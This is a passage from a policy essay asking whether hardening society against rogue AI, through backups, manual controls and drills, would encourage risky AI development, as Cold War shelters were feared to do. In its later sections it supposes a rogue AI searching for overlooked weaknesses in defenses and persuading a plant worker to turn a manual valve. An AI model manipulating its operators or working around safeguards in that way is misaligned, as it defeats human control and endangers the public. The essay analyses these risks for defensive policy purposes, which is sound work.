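Hardening society against rogue AI seems less likely to embolden developers than effective shelters would have been to embolden presidents. But it could still embolden the officials and customers who might otherwise restrain developers.

Officials are more like the presidents in the Cold War argument because they answer for the whole country. Jackson writes that resilience measures would "support national racing" toward more advanced AI, but he also gives a reason these measures might slow the race. In his hypothetical, a country that gets advanced AI second but has 5 percent lower costs from AI accidents than the winner eventually gains more from the technology. A government that believed this would be less afraid of coming second.

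In the earlier example of a developer choosing between a cautious and a powerful system, the developer switched to the powerful one when hardening halved only the harm from a disaster. If hardening also halves the harm from losing the race, from 30 to 15, the cautious system's expected harm is 10 and the powerful system's is about 11, so the developer stays with the cautious one. Protection against a rival's cyberattacks might have this effect, since it would make losing less dangerous.

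Hardening could also make customers more willing to buy risky AI models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a market in which businesses that use AI models bear some of the costs of safety failures, so they will pay more for safer models. This gives providers a reason to invest in safety. A hospital with good manual backups would lose less when a model failed, so it might settle for a cheaper, less safe one. The paper leaves out catastrophic risks, so it cannot show how much this effect would matter in a disaster.

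Some hardening would make developers more cautious. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that governments may rescue AI companies that essential services depend on, and that protected companies may take greater risks, though the evidence for this is mixed. If hospitals and utilities could operate without a company's models, the government could more easily let the company fail or order a model offline. Jackson also wants data centers to be able to shut down one misbehaving system without cutting off their other customers. That would make a threat to shut down a dangerous model more credible.

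### Which defenses would alarm a rival

One way to judge whether a defense is harmless is to ask what a country would lose by giving it to a rival. The United States would lose almost nothing by giving China instructions for restarting a power grid without AI. *Against racing to AGI* lists societal adaptation among the subjects on which rival states could cooperate. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) propose a resilience agenda for American infrastructure, where they say AI adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against its risks. Such an agenda need not threaten other countries.

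Other defenses require abilities that are also useful for attack. An AI system that finds security holes for companies to patch can also find holes for spies to exploit. A government could make this search less alarming to rivals by publishing each hole after companies had patched it, which would also help protect those rivals. Research on vaccines against engineered germs may involve making or studying dangerous germs, whereas improving ventilation in buildings does not. Strong encryption cannot damage a rival's computers, but it can hide an AI project from a government watching for signs of a race.

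However, governments may judge a defense by the policies around it, as some American analysts did with Soviet civil defense. A Chinese official who read Jackson's remark about national racing could conclude that the United States was building resilience to prepare for a reckless race. This is plausible, but Soviet civil defense would have reduced the number of people American retaliation could kill. Backup power in American hospitals would barely affect China's ability to harm the United States in a nuclear war or to attack American data centers. China would have better reasons to worry about what American companies were building.

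### Would drills calm people or mobilize them?

Cold War civil defense drills and evacuation plans provoked protests, and there is little evidence that they made Americans complacent. Preparing people for AI failures could have a similar effect, because it would remind them that AI can go wrong. Jackson suggests that people keep some money in an account their AI agent cannot reach, check important AI advice independently, and report AI misbehavior through a channel modeled on the "See Something, Say Something" campaign against terrorism.

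It could also add to existing hostility. Jackson notes that someone apparently opposed to building a data center fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councilman in 2026. Most alarmed people would presumably do something more ordinary, such as asking their representatives for stricter rules.

Jackson wants governments to respond well to AI accidents, partly because a poor response could cause a backlash that set back national AI efforts. But if public anger is one of the few things restraining developers, competent emergency services could weaken that restraint. This argument is stronger than the old warning about a false sense of security, because it holds even if people judge their protection correctly. Still, if governments kept emergency services weak so that accidents would provoke demands for regulation, they would be accepting deaths they could have prevented. Publishing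 a full account of each accident would warn the public without making the harm worse.

A government could measure how drills affect support for stricter limits on AI by holding them first in some randomly chosen cities, then surveying people there and elsewhere.

### Many harms instead of one war

Fallout shelters were useful mainly in a nuclear war, but hardening society against rogue AI would also help with crime and ordinary accidents. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, Schneier (2026) is especially concerned about people using AI to break into other systems and about AI systems doing so on their own, without malice. Jackson gives the example of a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike, which involved no rogue AI. It crashed Windows computers in businesses, airlines and other essential services, costing about $13 billion worldwide. Manual backups would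 have helped during that outage too.

Because of these everyday benefits, hardening can raise the chance of disaster by more before it does net harm. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year of an AI disaster costing $800 billion, and hardening would reduce the cost to $500 billion. Based on disaster losses alone, hardening does net harm if it raises the yearly chance above 1.6 percent. If it also prevents $10 billion a year in crime and accidents, the chance would have to rise above 3.6 percent. Comparing disasters with crime in dollars is crude, especially if the disaster would kill many people.

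AI accidents also vary in severity. Jackson describes four possible futures, from occasional small failures to a "firestorm" of damage that falls short of human extinction. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complicated systems whose parts are closely linked. Small AI accidents would at least show whether backups worked, whereas the United States could not have tested its shelters in a small nuclear war.

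But small accidents are also warnings. If society recovers from them too easily, developers may continue as before until a much larger one happens. This is a good reason to require companies to report accidents even when nobody is hurt. Jackson also recommends ways to find out quickly what caused an incident, which would help people learn from failures even when hardening has reduced the harm.

### When an AI system outgrows the defenses

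Earth piled against a basement wall blocks fallout however clever the attacker is, but a rogue AI could search for whatever the defenders had overlooked. A much more capable AI would probably find more. The Knight First Amendment Institute article's case for resilience to misuse depends on whether a given ability helps attackers or defenders more. The article notes that attackers can use a new ability without waiting for a large organization to adopt it.

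A power company that withstands every attack by this year's models learns little about how it would fare against far more capable ones. If hardening does not reduce the harm from those models, any increase it causes in the chance of a disaster is a net loss, apart from hardening's everyday benefits. The nuclear analogy is most persuasive in this case. Critics in 1961 feared that people would trust shelters that could not save them, and a developer might now trust defenses that had worked only against weaker models.

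An advocate of hardening could reply that some defenses do not require outwitting the AI. For example, a water plant's emergency valve could be kept off any network, so that a worker has to turn it by hand. This would stop many attacks, but an AI might still persuade the worker to turn it. Keeping limits on AI capabilities as well, as Bernardi and colleagues recommend, is safer than removing those limits because tests of hardening succeeded.

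### What makes a defense less likely to encourage risk

The differences between nuclear weapons and AI suggest several things to check before building a defense:

| Feature | Less likely to encourage risk | More likely to encourage risk |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Backup power for hospital patients | A promise to rescue a failing AI company |
| Effect on a rival's ability to retaliate or sabotage | Manual controls at a water plant | A data center that no rival can disrupt |
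| Usefulness for attack | Screening orders for DNA | A secret collection of software flaws |
| Timing | Routine patching before any crisis | A plan to cut off foreign networks once a crisis begins |
| Everyday value | Repair crews that also respond to storms | Equipment useful only against superintelligence |
| Knowledge of its limits | Regular drills in restarting the grid | An emergency shutdown that nobody has tried |
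| Connection to AI releases | Hospital funding unrelated to AI releases | A rule allowing riskier models once hospitals pass a test |

Timing matters because a sudden defensive measure can look like preparation for an attack. This made evacuation more awkward than permanent shelters. Similarly, a country that suddenly cut its foreign connections might appear to be preparing a cyberattack.

Some of these features conflict. Publishing the results of a drill helps leaders avoid overconfidence but can show an attacker where the defenses are weak. A government could publish how long each region took to restore power but limit the details of what failed to the people responsible for fixing it.
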